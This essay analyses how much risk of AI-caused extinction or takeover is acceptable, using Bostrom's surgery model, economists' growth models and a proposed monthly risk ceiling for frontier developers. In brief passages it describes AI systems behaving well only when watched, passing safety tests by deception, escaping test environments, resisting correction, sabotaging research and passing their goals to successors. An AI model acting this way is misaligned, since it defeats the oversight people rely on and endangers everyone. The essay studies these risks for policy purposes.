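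Suppose a company does all this and finds that, of the agent tasks its evaluators rated 1 percent likely to go wrong, 3 percent did. It should correct the evaluators' estimates for similar tasks. It also has reason to distrust their 1 percent estimate for a much larger harm, especially if they used the same methods and made the same optimistic assumptions about safeguards. But it should not multiply every estimate by three and treat the results as calibrated. The testicular cancer model failed when applied to a different group of patients with the same disease, and a stolen password and the loss of human control differ far more than those two groups did. A more capable model might also make fewer small mistakes because it is better at detecting when it is being watched, in which case the record would improve while the larger danger grew.

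The correction is most reliable for the part of the larger risk that the small failures measure. Suppose a company estimates a 2 percent chance per year that an agent escapes its test environment, and a 1 in 20 chance that an escape leads to a catastrophe. The estimated risk of catastrophe is then 0.1 percent a year. If its logs and those of other companies show that escapes are three times as frequent as evaluators expected, the estimate should rise to 0.3 percent, which could put it above a threshold. The 1 in 20 figure would still be a guess, because contained escapes can't be used to calibrate it, however many there are.

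The weights shouldn't carry over either. A company might reasonably block a suspicious request only when the chance of abuse is above 20 percent, because each wrong block annoys a paying customer. An evaluator whose verdicts have the highest net benefit at that threshold may be a poor choice for a decision with a threshold of 1 percent, where missed dangers count far more. Before hiring an evaluator to judge larger risks, the company should rescore the evaluator's track record at the lower threshold and examine most closely the cases the evaluator cleared.

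## Bostrom's surgery comparison and the 97 percent threshold

No track record can show whether an estimate of extinction risk is right, but people can still work out how much risk they would accept. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does this for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares building it to heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as some opponents do. The patient may die on the operating table, but will die of the disease without the operation. Superintelligence is the operation, and the disease is ageing and the other causes of death that kill 170,000 people a day.

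The catastrophe in the paper is human extinction. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway. He leaves the interests of people who might be born later for future work.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom's simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. The average person alive has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 percent of people that age die each year, and someone whose risk stayed at that level would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. If the probability of failure is *x*, launching gives each person an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 if *x* is below 97 percent.

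This is the medical formula, with "don't launch" as the treatment and "a launch would kill everyone" as the disease. If a launch would kill everyone, holding back gains 40 years, so B is 40. If it would have gone well, holding back loses 1,400 minus 40 years, so H is 1,360. The threshold H/(B + H) is 1,360/1,400, or 97 percent.

The threshold depends heavily on how much life a successful launch adds. If people would live 60 more years with a successful launch and 40 without one, H is only 20 and the threshold falls to 20/60, or 33 percent. Bostrom also lets the quality of life change. If each year after the launch is twice as good as a year now, the threshold rises from 33 to 67 percent.

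The 97 percent figure also depends on someone today valuing a year of life in the 31st century as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At Bostrom's medium rate of 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 and the 40 years about 18. This lowers the threshold for launching now rather than never to 44 percent.

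People may also value the first extra decades of life more than later ones. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom represents this by raising the value of a life to the power of 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. With no discounting, this lowers the threshold only to 93 percent. The adjustment looks too small, because someone with these preferences would accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining years.

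### Choosing a launch date

Many people who want to delay superintelligence still want it built eventually. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that never building it would be a great tragedy, but they expect that rushing would kill everyone. They see the choice as between rushing and taking the time to do the job properly.

Most of Bostrom's paper is about this choice of timing. Before the launch, people die at a constant rate *m*₀ of 1/40 a year, and after a successful one at a rate *m*₁ of 1/1,400. Safety research reduces the risk of a failed launch by a fixed fraction each year, so a risk that starts at *p*₀ is *p*₀e^(−*rt*) after *t* years. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Average life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

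(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

At that point, the life lost by waiting slightly longer equals the life saved by the extra safety. If the risk is already lower, launching at once is best under the model. The table shows the formula's results for several starting risks and rates of safety progress.

| Risk of a launch today | Risk falls 1 percent a year | 10 percent a year | 50 percent a year | 90 percent a year |
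|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20 percent | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50 percent | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80 percent | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| **Risk at which to launch** | 69 percent | 19 percent | 3.4 percent | 1.0 percent |

Bostrom emphasizes that the waits are mostly short, because a long wait is unnecessary if safety progress is very fast and useless if it is very slow. But launching after a short wait can still be very dangerous. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch under the model is after nine years, when there is still a 19 percent chance that everyone dies.

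Discounting at 3 percent lengthens that wait to 11 years, because it gives less weight to the centuries that a successful launch would add. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to 7 years and the acceptable risk rises to 25 percent. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, the acceptable risk in this case would be only 34 percent, because people would want the best possible chance of living to see it.

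### Why the best pause is late and short

Safety research probably won't advance at a steady rate. Before researchers have AGI, an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, they have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once AGI exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then several slower years, then a long period of very slow progress. In his scenarios, these stages reduce the risk by 70 percent, 25 percent, 5 or 10 percent, and 2 percent a year, respectively.

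With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, waiting is worthwhile during the initial burst of safety progress if the risk is above 3 percent. That threshold rises to 12 percent once safety work cuts the risk by only 25 percent a year, and to 37 percent once it cuts the risk by only 5 percent a year. Suppose the risk is 30 percent when AGI arrives and the burst lasts four months. The risk falls to 20 percent by the end of the burst and to 15 percent a year later. Progress then slows to 5 percent a year, and the launch should go ahead after a pause of 16 months because the risk is below the 37 percent threshold.

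This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios, he recommends speeding up the work before AGI to reach the productive testing period sooner.

In another version of the model, nobody knows the initial risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers run a pass-or-fail test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that the system fails equals its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. A pass lowers the estimate to 24 percent, and a fail raises it to 64 percent. The best plan then becomes a rule for responding to test results, as with the medical testing thresholds, instead of a fixed date.

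The case for a late pause is weaker if the system recognizes the tests and behaves well only during them. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) calls safety testing largely circular for this reason. A system capable enough to give researchers the burst of progress may also be capable enough to pass the tests by deception.

### A one-year pause that halves the risk

Suppose the world can either launch superintelligence today or pause for a year and halve the risk. If today's risk is *p*, launching today gives each person (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years on average. With Bostrom's mortality rate of 1 in 40, about 2.5 percent of people die during the pause. The average with a pause is therefore about

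1 + 0.975 × (1 − *p*/2) × 1,400 years,

where the 1 is the year of the pause itself. This is the larger number if *p* is above 4.7 percent.

But an annual death rate of 1 in 40 is too high for a short pause. It matches the average remaining life, but it assumes that deaths are spread evenly over time, whereas most people now alive will die decades from now. About 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.78 percent of eight billion. At that rate, the pause is worthwhile if the risk is above 1.4 percent.

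| Share of the risk that a one-year pause removes | Threshold if 1 in 40 people die each year | Threshold at the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 2.7 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 50 percent | 4.7 percent | 1.4 percent |
| 25 percent | 8.9 percent | 2.7 percent |
| 10 percent | 20 percent | 6.6 percent |

The threshold is therefore 97 percent for the choice between now and never but only a few percent for the choice between now and next year, even though the same people have the same amount to gain. The thresholds differ because never launching gives up the 1,400 years for certain, while a one-year pause only postpones them, except for the people who die in the meantime. If a pause made the launch no safer, its threshold in the first column would also be 97 percent. Someone who cites that figure against a pause is assuming either that the pause would never end or that nobody would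 learn anything from it.

The length of life after a successful launch matters much less here. If it were a million years instead of 1,400, the 4.7 percent would rise only to 4.8 percent. Impatience about future benefits matters more. With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, the threshold at the actual death rate is 4.2 percent instead of 1.4 percent.

The threshold also depends on who is choosing. A person with a 1 in 10 chance of dying in the coming year should prefer the pause only if the risk is above 18 percent. For someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the threshold is 0.06 percent. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict of interests and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favor an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

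These thresholds assume that the pause ends on schedule and has no side effects. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to military programs or less careful countries, for example, or computing power might build up during the pause and make later progress more abrupt. The pause might also become permanent, as each new group of decision-makers finds its own reasons to wait. A 5 percent chance of a permanent pause would raise the 1.4 percent threshold to about 10 percent.

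This danger depends on who imposes the pause. If the leading company stops while it is ahead, its pause ends when a competitor catches up, but by late 2026 no company had much of a lead. A government moratorium can last longer, and an international ban longer still, but only these could give safety researchers enough time if the work turns out to be slow. A fixed end date would reduce the chance of a permanent ban, as would a short suspension of large training runs agreed between the United States and China, which Bostrom suggests as a possibility.

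### The patient has not consented

Surgeons need their patients' consent, and Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions it. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. In his 2025 paper, he compares AI executives to a taxi driver who, unlike them, asks the passengers before jumping an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car.

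Häggström accepts that requiring every individual's consent is impractical, because one person could then block any technology that affects the whole world. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

In reply to a similar criticism, Bostrom has said that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the patient's choice without taking it away. This is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a company permission to act on the result. A defender of an early launch could respond that a pause is also imposed on people, including dying people who would gladly take the risk. That is a good reason to let the public decide, since either choice affects people who would have chosen differently.

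If people voted purely in their own interest, they would probably choose a stricter threshold than 1.4 percent. Deaths are concentrated among the old, so most people are less likely than average to die in a given year and would lose less from a pause.

People's actual preferences may be stricter still. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has put his own limit at 2 percent, which he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns that the risk would build up if companies applied such a limit to each new model separately. After 35 releases at 2 percent each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct. Bostrom's model avoids this problem because it has only one launch.

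### A chance that all die, or the certain death of most

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of extinction can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. The formula therefore gives the same score to a plan with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and a plan that is certain to kill 97 percent of people, chosen at random, and gives the survivors 1,400 years of life each. The second plan would leave 240 million people who could have children and rebuild, while the first would probably leave nobody. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future therefore has a reason to think the first plan is worse, even though nearly everyone would call the second an atrocity.

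Bostrom has replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected deaths are equal, and that the lottery's outcome is very unequal. The plans do differ in inequality, but the distinction between killing and letting technology advance is less convincing when a company knowingly launches a system that will probably kill everyone.

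*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* uses the same equivalence to argue for extreme caution about the possibility that a particle collider in New York could destroy the Earth. One published upper limit on this risk corresponded to 120 expected deaths. The paper argues that nobody would have allowed the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people, so a risk at that limit was also unacceptable.

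For AI, the comparison has to include the lives that an earlier launch could save, a benefit with no equivalent in the collider's case. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, though he doesn't treat the figure as decisive. At current rates, 8,000 people die every 68 minutes. If superintelligence would prevent most of those deaths, the one-in-a-million risk would be worth taking on a person-affecting calculation to avoid a delay of even a few hours.

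### Other routes to a longer life

The 97 percent threshold depends on the assumption that without superintelligence people will go on dying at today's rate. Medicine might instead slow ageing, perhaps with the help of narrower AI. If there is a 25 percent chance that people now alive will reach the 1,400-year life expectancy without superintelligence, their average life expectancy without a launch is 380 years and the threshold falls to 73 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, the threshold falls to 49 percent.

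Bostrom considers this possibility. He writes that if doctors could soon cut age-related decline by 90 percent, about as many people would die during a 50-year wait for safer AI as would now die during a wait of less than 10 years. He also models a sudden drop in deaths to the level expected after a successful launch, which lengthens the best pause, especially for people with a low discount rate. But the paper includes no estimate of how likely such a breakthrough is, although it covers the pace of safety research in great detail.

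In reply to critics, Bostrom has said that longevity research has been slow and that treatments might be too expensive to reach most of the world quickly. Both points are reasonable and justify giving such treatments a low probability, but the calculation should still include them, because even a 10 percent chance lowers the threshold by about ten percentage points. The same points also apply to superintelligence, whose treatments would also have to reach eight billion people.

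### Counting future generations

Unlike a patient's death in surgery, extinction would leave no one behind and prevent every later generation from existing. Bostrom's person-affecting calculation gives no weight to the loss of those later generations. He has said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as a complete morality, but considers it one part of ethics worth studying by itself. In 2003, he argued that an impersonal perspective, which also counts possible future people, could justify even very long delays.

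The surgery comparison is convincing only for individuals. Each person alive has a fatal condition, but humanity doesn't, since new people replace those who die. Few people seem to hold the pure person-affecting view anyway. If everyone became infertile but lived out happy lives, most people would still call it a disaster.

In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, the only goal is for humanity to survive and reach safe superintelligence, so individual deaths don't count. Waiting is dangerous only because something else, such as an engineered pandemic, might cause extinction first. If the annual risk of extinction from these other dangers is λ, and the risk of a launch falls at a rate of *r* a year, humanity should launch once the launch risk reaches λ/(λ + *r*). With λ at 0.1 percent and *r* at 10 percent, that is about 1 percent. Bostrom's formula gives 19 percent for the same *r*.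 Most of the difference comes from replacing a person's annual risk of death with humanity's much smaller annual risk of extinction.

In this model, a one-year pause that halves the risk is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.2 percent. The threshold for launching now rather than never is 100 percent, higher than Bostrom's, because a constant hazard will eventually end humanity and any chance of escaping it is better than none. Caring about future generations therefore justifies a longer pause but, in this model, never justifies giving up on superintelligence.

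People who care mainly about themselves can also give some weight to humanity's future. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, someone who would sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy for that future would wait nearly 20 years instead of 9. The risk at launch would then be about 6 percent instead of 19 percent.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) sets a far lower limit. It rejects the comparison with weighing a new drug's benefits against its side effects, because the risks of AI are global and extinction is permanent. It argues that AI development should be slow enough to make the existential risk negligible, for example below 0.001 percent per century. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that extinction could deprive humanity of the whole cosmos, in reply to some enthusiasts for rapid development who say that each year of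 delay puts another galaxy out of reach.

That argument shows why a short delay loses little, but it doesn't establish the 0.001 percent limit, which the paper gives without a calculation. Suppose the limit applies to the total risk from a single launch. If the risk starts at 10 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, reaching the limit takes 87 years, by which time most people now alive will have died. On a person-affecting view, this is far too long. In Binder's model, waiting that long is right only if the risk of extinction from all other causes is about one in a million a year. If that risk is instead 0.1 percent a year, humanity has about an 8 percent chance of dying out during the wait, which is nearly as high as the 10 percent risk it was trying to avoid.

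## Economists' models of growth against extinction risk

Bostrom measures the potential benefits of superintelligence mainly in extra years of life. Economists usually start with income and ask how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. They answer from the perspective of a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who wants the best outcome for everyone.

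The planner compares the value of the future without the AI, U₀, with its value if the AI works as hoped, U₁. Extinction counts as zero. If the probability of extinction is δ, building the AI is worthwhile when (1 − δ)U₁ is greater than U₀, which means

δ < 1 − U₀/U₁.

This is the treatment threshold again, where the treatment is holding the AI back. B is U₀, the future that extinction would destroy, and H is U₁ − U₀, the improvement people give up if the AI would have been safe.

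### Why extra wealth counts for less and less

An extra $1,000 a year transforms the life of someone who lives on $1,000 but barely affects a millionaire. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and a curvature parameter sets how fast the value of extra money falls as people get richer. When a person's consumption (what they spend on goods and services) doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if the curvature is 1, a quarter if it is 2, and an eighth if it is 3.

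At a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling. A curvature above 1 therefore limits H, because even unlimited wealth can't raise well-being past the ceiling.

The planner also needs to compare wealth with survival. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts from $10 million, the value typically used in US policy for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 per year of life, or about six times the average American's annual consumption of $40,000. At a curvature of 2, if a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 units, no amount of wealth can raise its value above 7. Someone who would otherwise stay at today's consumption should therefore accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of death in exchange for unlimited wealth.

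### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's first model, running an AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year. The planner chooses how many years to run it, after which consumption stays at the level it has reached.

In this model, running the AI for another year raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, and the planner switches the AI on. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. The planner stops the AI when that ratio reaches ten, because the risk then cancels out the gain.

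| Curvature | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Cumulative extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57 percent | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27 percent | 2 percent |

If the risk is 2 percent a year, the loss is 12 percent and the gain is 10 percent, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the curvature of the utility function. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

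The answer is just as sensitive to consumption per person, which statisticians can measure. In a later paper, Jones keeps the $10 million but puts consumption at $56,000 a person. A year of life is then worth about 4.5 times a year's consumption, and the AI with a 2 percent annual risk becomes worth running. At a curvature of 1, the accepted cumulative risk rises from zero to about 10 percent.

### When AI also lengthens life

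In Jones's second model, which also appears in the version published in 2024, people face a single risk of extinction at the start and, if they survive, keep the AI forever. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk the planner would accept.

| Curvature | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, half the deaths | Unlimited wealth at once | Unlimited wealth, half the deaths |
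|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35 percent | 57 percent | 93 percent | 95 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent | 7.1 percent | 30 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent | 2.6 percent | 27 percent |

At a curvature of 2 or 3, halving the death rate raises the threshold much more than unlimited wealth does, which hardly raises it. The ceiling on well-being limits the value of extra wealth but not of extra years of life. With Jones's discount rate, the future is worth 50 years of life per person at today's death rate and 67 years at half that rate. Even if the AI added no wealth, the threshold would be 1 − 50/67, or 25 percent.

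Most of the 29 percent therefore comes from a medical assumption. Like Bostrom's 97 percent, the threshold would fall if medicine could achieve some of the same gains without the dangerous AI.

### The highest tolerable probability of doom

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk a benevolent planner would tolerate from an AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the important decisions. They define "doom" as human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and they assign both a value of zero in their calculations.

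In their baseline, the curvature is 1.5, the planner discounts future well-being by 3 percent a year, and growth rises from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. They consider several ways the takeover could go wrong. The AI might have the wrong goals from the start and kill everyone immediately. It might start with good goals but resist correction when circumstances change, and cause extinction decades later. Or the danger might build up as the economy grows.

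| What could happen after the takeover | Limit at curvature 1 | Limit at 1.5 | Limit at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate extinction | 45 percent | 0.28 percent | 0.001 percent |
| Extinction after 50 years, plus a 0.003 percent risk of immediate extinction | Any probability | 1.2 percent | Not acceptable |
| Certain extinction at a later date | At least 42 years away | At least 196 years away | At least 379 years away |
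| Annual risk that rises with consumption and levels off | 1.7 percent a year | 0.009 percent a year | 0.00004 percent a year |

If the annual risk instead keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner rejects the AI in the baseline case. At a curvature of 0.7, the planner accepts any risk of immediate extinction short of certainty, because growth of 30 percent a year makes the future infinitely valuable. (One passage of the paper prints the 0.28 percent as 0.0028 percent, but its table and summary agree on 0.28.)

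These limits apply to the risk once an AI takes over, whereas most public estimates of doom also account for the chance that no such AI arrives. For a group of forecasters who put doom at 0.38 percent, Growiec and Prettner assume, as an illustration, a 20 percent chance that the AI arrives and a 10 percent chance that it then takes over. Together with their other assumptions, this implies a 19 percent risk of doom after a takeover. Comparing the 0.38 percent estimate directly with the 0.28 percent limit would make a plan look nearly acceptable when its risk is almost 70 times the limit.

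### Why the thresholds are so far apart

With a utility curvature of 2, the planner in Jones's model accepts a 4.9 percent risk of extinction. The planner in Growiec and Prettner's model accepts a 0.001 percent risk, despite expecting much faster growth. Most of the difference comes from how the two models value being alive today.

Jones sets that value from the $10 million figure. Growiec and Prettner instead treat life at bare subsistence as no better than death, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. If people consume $47,000 a year, subsistence is one dollar a year. At a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption. People already have 99.5 percent of the well-being that unlimited wealth could give them, so no growth rate could justify an extinction risk of even half a percent.

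The next table repeats their calculation for immediate extinction with a year of life worth six years' consumption, as in Jones's model, and everything else unchanged.

| Curvature | Threshold in the paper | Threshold with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 percent | 59 percent |
| 1.5 | 0.28 percent | 16 percent |
| 2 | 0.001 percent | 8 percent |

Growiec and Prettner call their results robust after trying many growth rates, discount rates and curvatures, but they never vary today's consumption relative to subsistence. Changing that ratio moves the baseline threshold from 0.28 percent to 16 percent. The near-zero thresholds are therefore weak evidence that society should reject all but the safest AI.

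Researchers can measure some of these inputs. They estimate the value of life from choices such as how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs, though those choices involve small risks to one person. They estimate curvature, the rate at which extra income becomes less valuable, from how people save, work and take financial risks, but nobody has observed what a 55-fold rise in income does for someone who is already comfortable. Researchers will be able to measure AI's effects on growth and death rates as people use it. How much the loss from extinction matters, beyond the deaths of people now alive, is a moral judgement.

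### Discounting and other dangers

If every future year is equally good, the years more than a century from now make up 5 percent of the future's present value at a discount rate of 3 percent, and 82 percent at a rate of 0.2 percent. The discount rate therefore largely determines how much worse extinction is than the deaths of everyone alive.

A lower discount rate can make the planner more or less cautious. In Jones's model with unlimited wealth and a curvature of 2, reducing the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points lowers the threshold from 7 to 3 percent if AI has no effect on deaths. If AI halves the death rate, the same reduction raises the threshold from 30 to 91 percent, because many future generations would also live longer. Part of that increase occurs because the population keeps growing as deaths fall. When Jones instead fixes the number of births and doubles the length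 of life, the threshold with no discounting is 50 percent.

Economists can't settle the discount rate from data either. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites experiments in which people discount the future by an average of 33 percent a year, while models of whole economies typically use about 5 percent. Growiec and Prettner also argue that extinction risk makes people impatient. Parents can partly offset their own mortality by having children who outlive them, but extinction would kill the children too. They conclude that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it.

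This paradox holds for small reductions in risk but not for large ones. Suppose people discount the future by 1 percent a year for reasons other than extinction risk. Cutting the annual extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points adds about 8 years to the discounted future if the risk starts at 0.2 percent, but only about 1 year if it starts at 2 percent. Eliminating the risk adds 17 years in the first case and 67 in the second. A society that believes its extinction risk is high might reasonably care less about small safety measures, but it has more reason to eliminate the risk entirely.

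Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object in *Existential Risk and Growth* that many models treat a world without new technology as perfectly safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, growth can reduce the total risk by bringing protective inventions sooner and by making people rich enough to pay for safety.

Growiec and Prettner reply that AI is far more dangerous than the other threats it might remove. That may be true, but their baseline threshold is only 0.28 percent, so removing even a small risk can raise it a lot. The threshold would rise to 0.6 percent if a safe AI removed an extinction risk of 0.01 percent a year, and to 3.5 percent if it removed a risk of 0.1 percent a year.

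### Who gets the gains

Even if everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, as Jones assumes, rich and poor people should disagree about whether to switch on the AI. At a curvature of 2, someone with half the average American's consumption should want to switch it on if the annual risk is below 4 percent, and someone with twice the average only if the risk is below 0.8 percent.

The formula gives a negative value to any life lived on less than about $5,700 a year, although billions of people live on less and want to stay alive. It was fitted to average Americans, so it can't show how much risk the world's poor would accept.

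The gains from AI may also go mainly to the people who own it. Someone whose income and health stay the same has no reason to accept added extinction risk, however fast average income grows. Jones's thresholds are therefore too high for a society that doesn't share the gains, unless the planner doesn't care who receives them.

The people who decide may not share the planner's interests. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few political leaders and chief executives will probably make the choice, and that many of them seem unusually willing to take risks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers in a race. The planner in this model demands a larger gain before deployment than either developer does, because a catastrophe would harm both developers.

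### Paying to reduce the risk

All these thresholds treat the danger as fixed. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) instead assumes that society will build the AI and can pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

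In the baseline, the extinction risk over the next ten years is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. This calculation counts only people now alive. Giving weight to one future generation of the same size raises the best spending to 29.5 percent of GDP a year.

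With the baseline assumptions, this model also implies a treatment threshold of about 0.24 percent for the ten-year risk. Above that, the first dollar of safety spending does more good than it would elsewhere.

The weakest input is how effective the spending would be, because nobody knows what trillions of dollars of safety research would achieve. Jones ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

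Growiec and Prettner find an even greater willingness to pay. At a curvature of 1, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still about 80 percent. Using Jones's value therefore overturns their threshold but not the case for spending on safety, although that case assumes that growth of 30 percent a year continues forever.

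Even when building the AI now is better than never building it, waiting to make it safer may be better still, as in Bostrom's model. Jones accepts this and says the fixed-risk calculation applies once the risk cannot be reduced further.

Houlden's *The AI Dilemma*, a follow-up to Jones's model, tests a six-month pause before running an AI that brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent extinction risk a year. The pause cuts the annual risk by a twentieth or a tenth. It is worthwhile only if the curvature of utility is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause makes the larger cut in risk. With higher curvature, a planner would run the AI for only a few years, so making it slightly safer would bring little benefit.

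Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but later found that the code had missed some cases in which pausing was worthwhile. A corrected calculation would still depend on how fast safety research reduces the risk, a rate that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats as uncertain.

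## A ceiling of 1 percent a month

The economists' thresholds apply to a single decision about whether to build the AI, but a regulator supervising companies while they build it needs a limit that applies every month. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, suggested such a limit in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Its example is that "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month", with independent assessors estimating the risk. Existential risk here means the risk of an AI takeover that would permanently disempower humanity and might kill everyone.

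### Four ways to slow development

The group lists four options for the US government, roughly from easiest to hardest, and the ceiling is the last. The first is a mandatory pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. The group sees this as a stopgap.

The second option sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so they would mainly check that the company publishes the results of its safety work and most of the code. A company that hid capability research in the safety share would then be paying for research that its competitors could use.

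The third option limits which models may help with AI research, for example by allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This slows progress most when AI is improving fastest. It also delays when a model could sabotage the research or train its successor to share its goals. The group wants the government to choose either this rule or the compute shares.

Under the fourth option, several outside assessors would have employee-level access to each company. They would estimate the risk from each company's operations over a coming period, and the regulator would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company.

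Lifland and colleagues think this ceiling would be the best regime if governments implemented it well, because the speed of progress is only a stand-in for danger. Under a ceiling, a company could move faster by making its models safer, an incentive that a compute limit doesn't provide. The company would have a reason to use a safer design even if it were ten times less efficient. If it caught a model trying to pass its goals on to its successor, it could withdraw that model, which would help more than slowing down. A ceiling would also slow development mainly in the late stages, when the danger is greater and the models can do more of the safety research, whereas a fixed compute share adds most of its extra time early on.

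The group also lists ways the fourth option could go wrong. It depends on assessors making accurate estimates, which critics doubt anyone can do. Companies would press assessors for low estimates. A government could use an unfavorable assessment to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove the bias. Assessors who look only a few months ahead might leave out the harm from rivals copying a company's models, and would give the company little reason to fund long-term safety research.

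They would also need to agree on when a takeover has happened. If the test is a billion deaths, governments may have lost the power to respond long before that point. An earlier test, such as whether a chief executive can still switch off the company's own data center, is more useful but harder to define.

### From a monthly limit to a total

The group reached 1 percent by working backwards from the total risk it thought achievable. In its example, a full-speed "takeoff" takes 18 months to go from an AI that fully automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The chance of a takeover in that time is 75 percent. Assessors and a ceiling could reduce it to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three companies, that is roughly 1 percent each a month.

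Over 18 months, one company with a risk of 1 percent a month has a cumulative risk of 1 − 0.99^18, or 16.5 percent. Three such companies with independent risks have a combined risk of 1 − 0.99^54, or 42 percent.

| Companies, each at 1 percent a month | After 18 months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5 percent | 26 percent |
| 3 | 42 percent | 60 percent |
| 5 | 60 percent | 78 percent |

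But 18 months is the length of a takeoff at full speed, and the ceiling is meant to slow it down. If the ceiling added a year, three companies at 1 percent a month each would reach a combined 60 percent. To stay at 40 percent over the 30 months, each would have to average about 0.57 percent a month.

A limit per company also lets the total risk grow whenever another company starts developing frontier AI. A government that cares about the total would have to cap it and divide the allowance among the companies. The total would be lower than in the table if the companies' risks were not independent. Three companies that use the same methods might all fail under the same conditions, and their combined risk would then be closer to 16.5 percent than to 42 percent.

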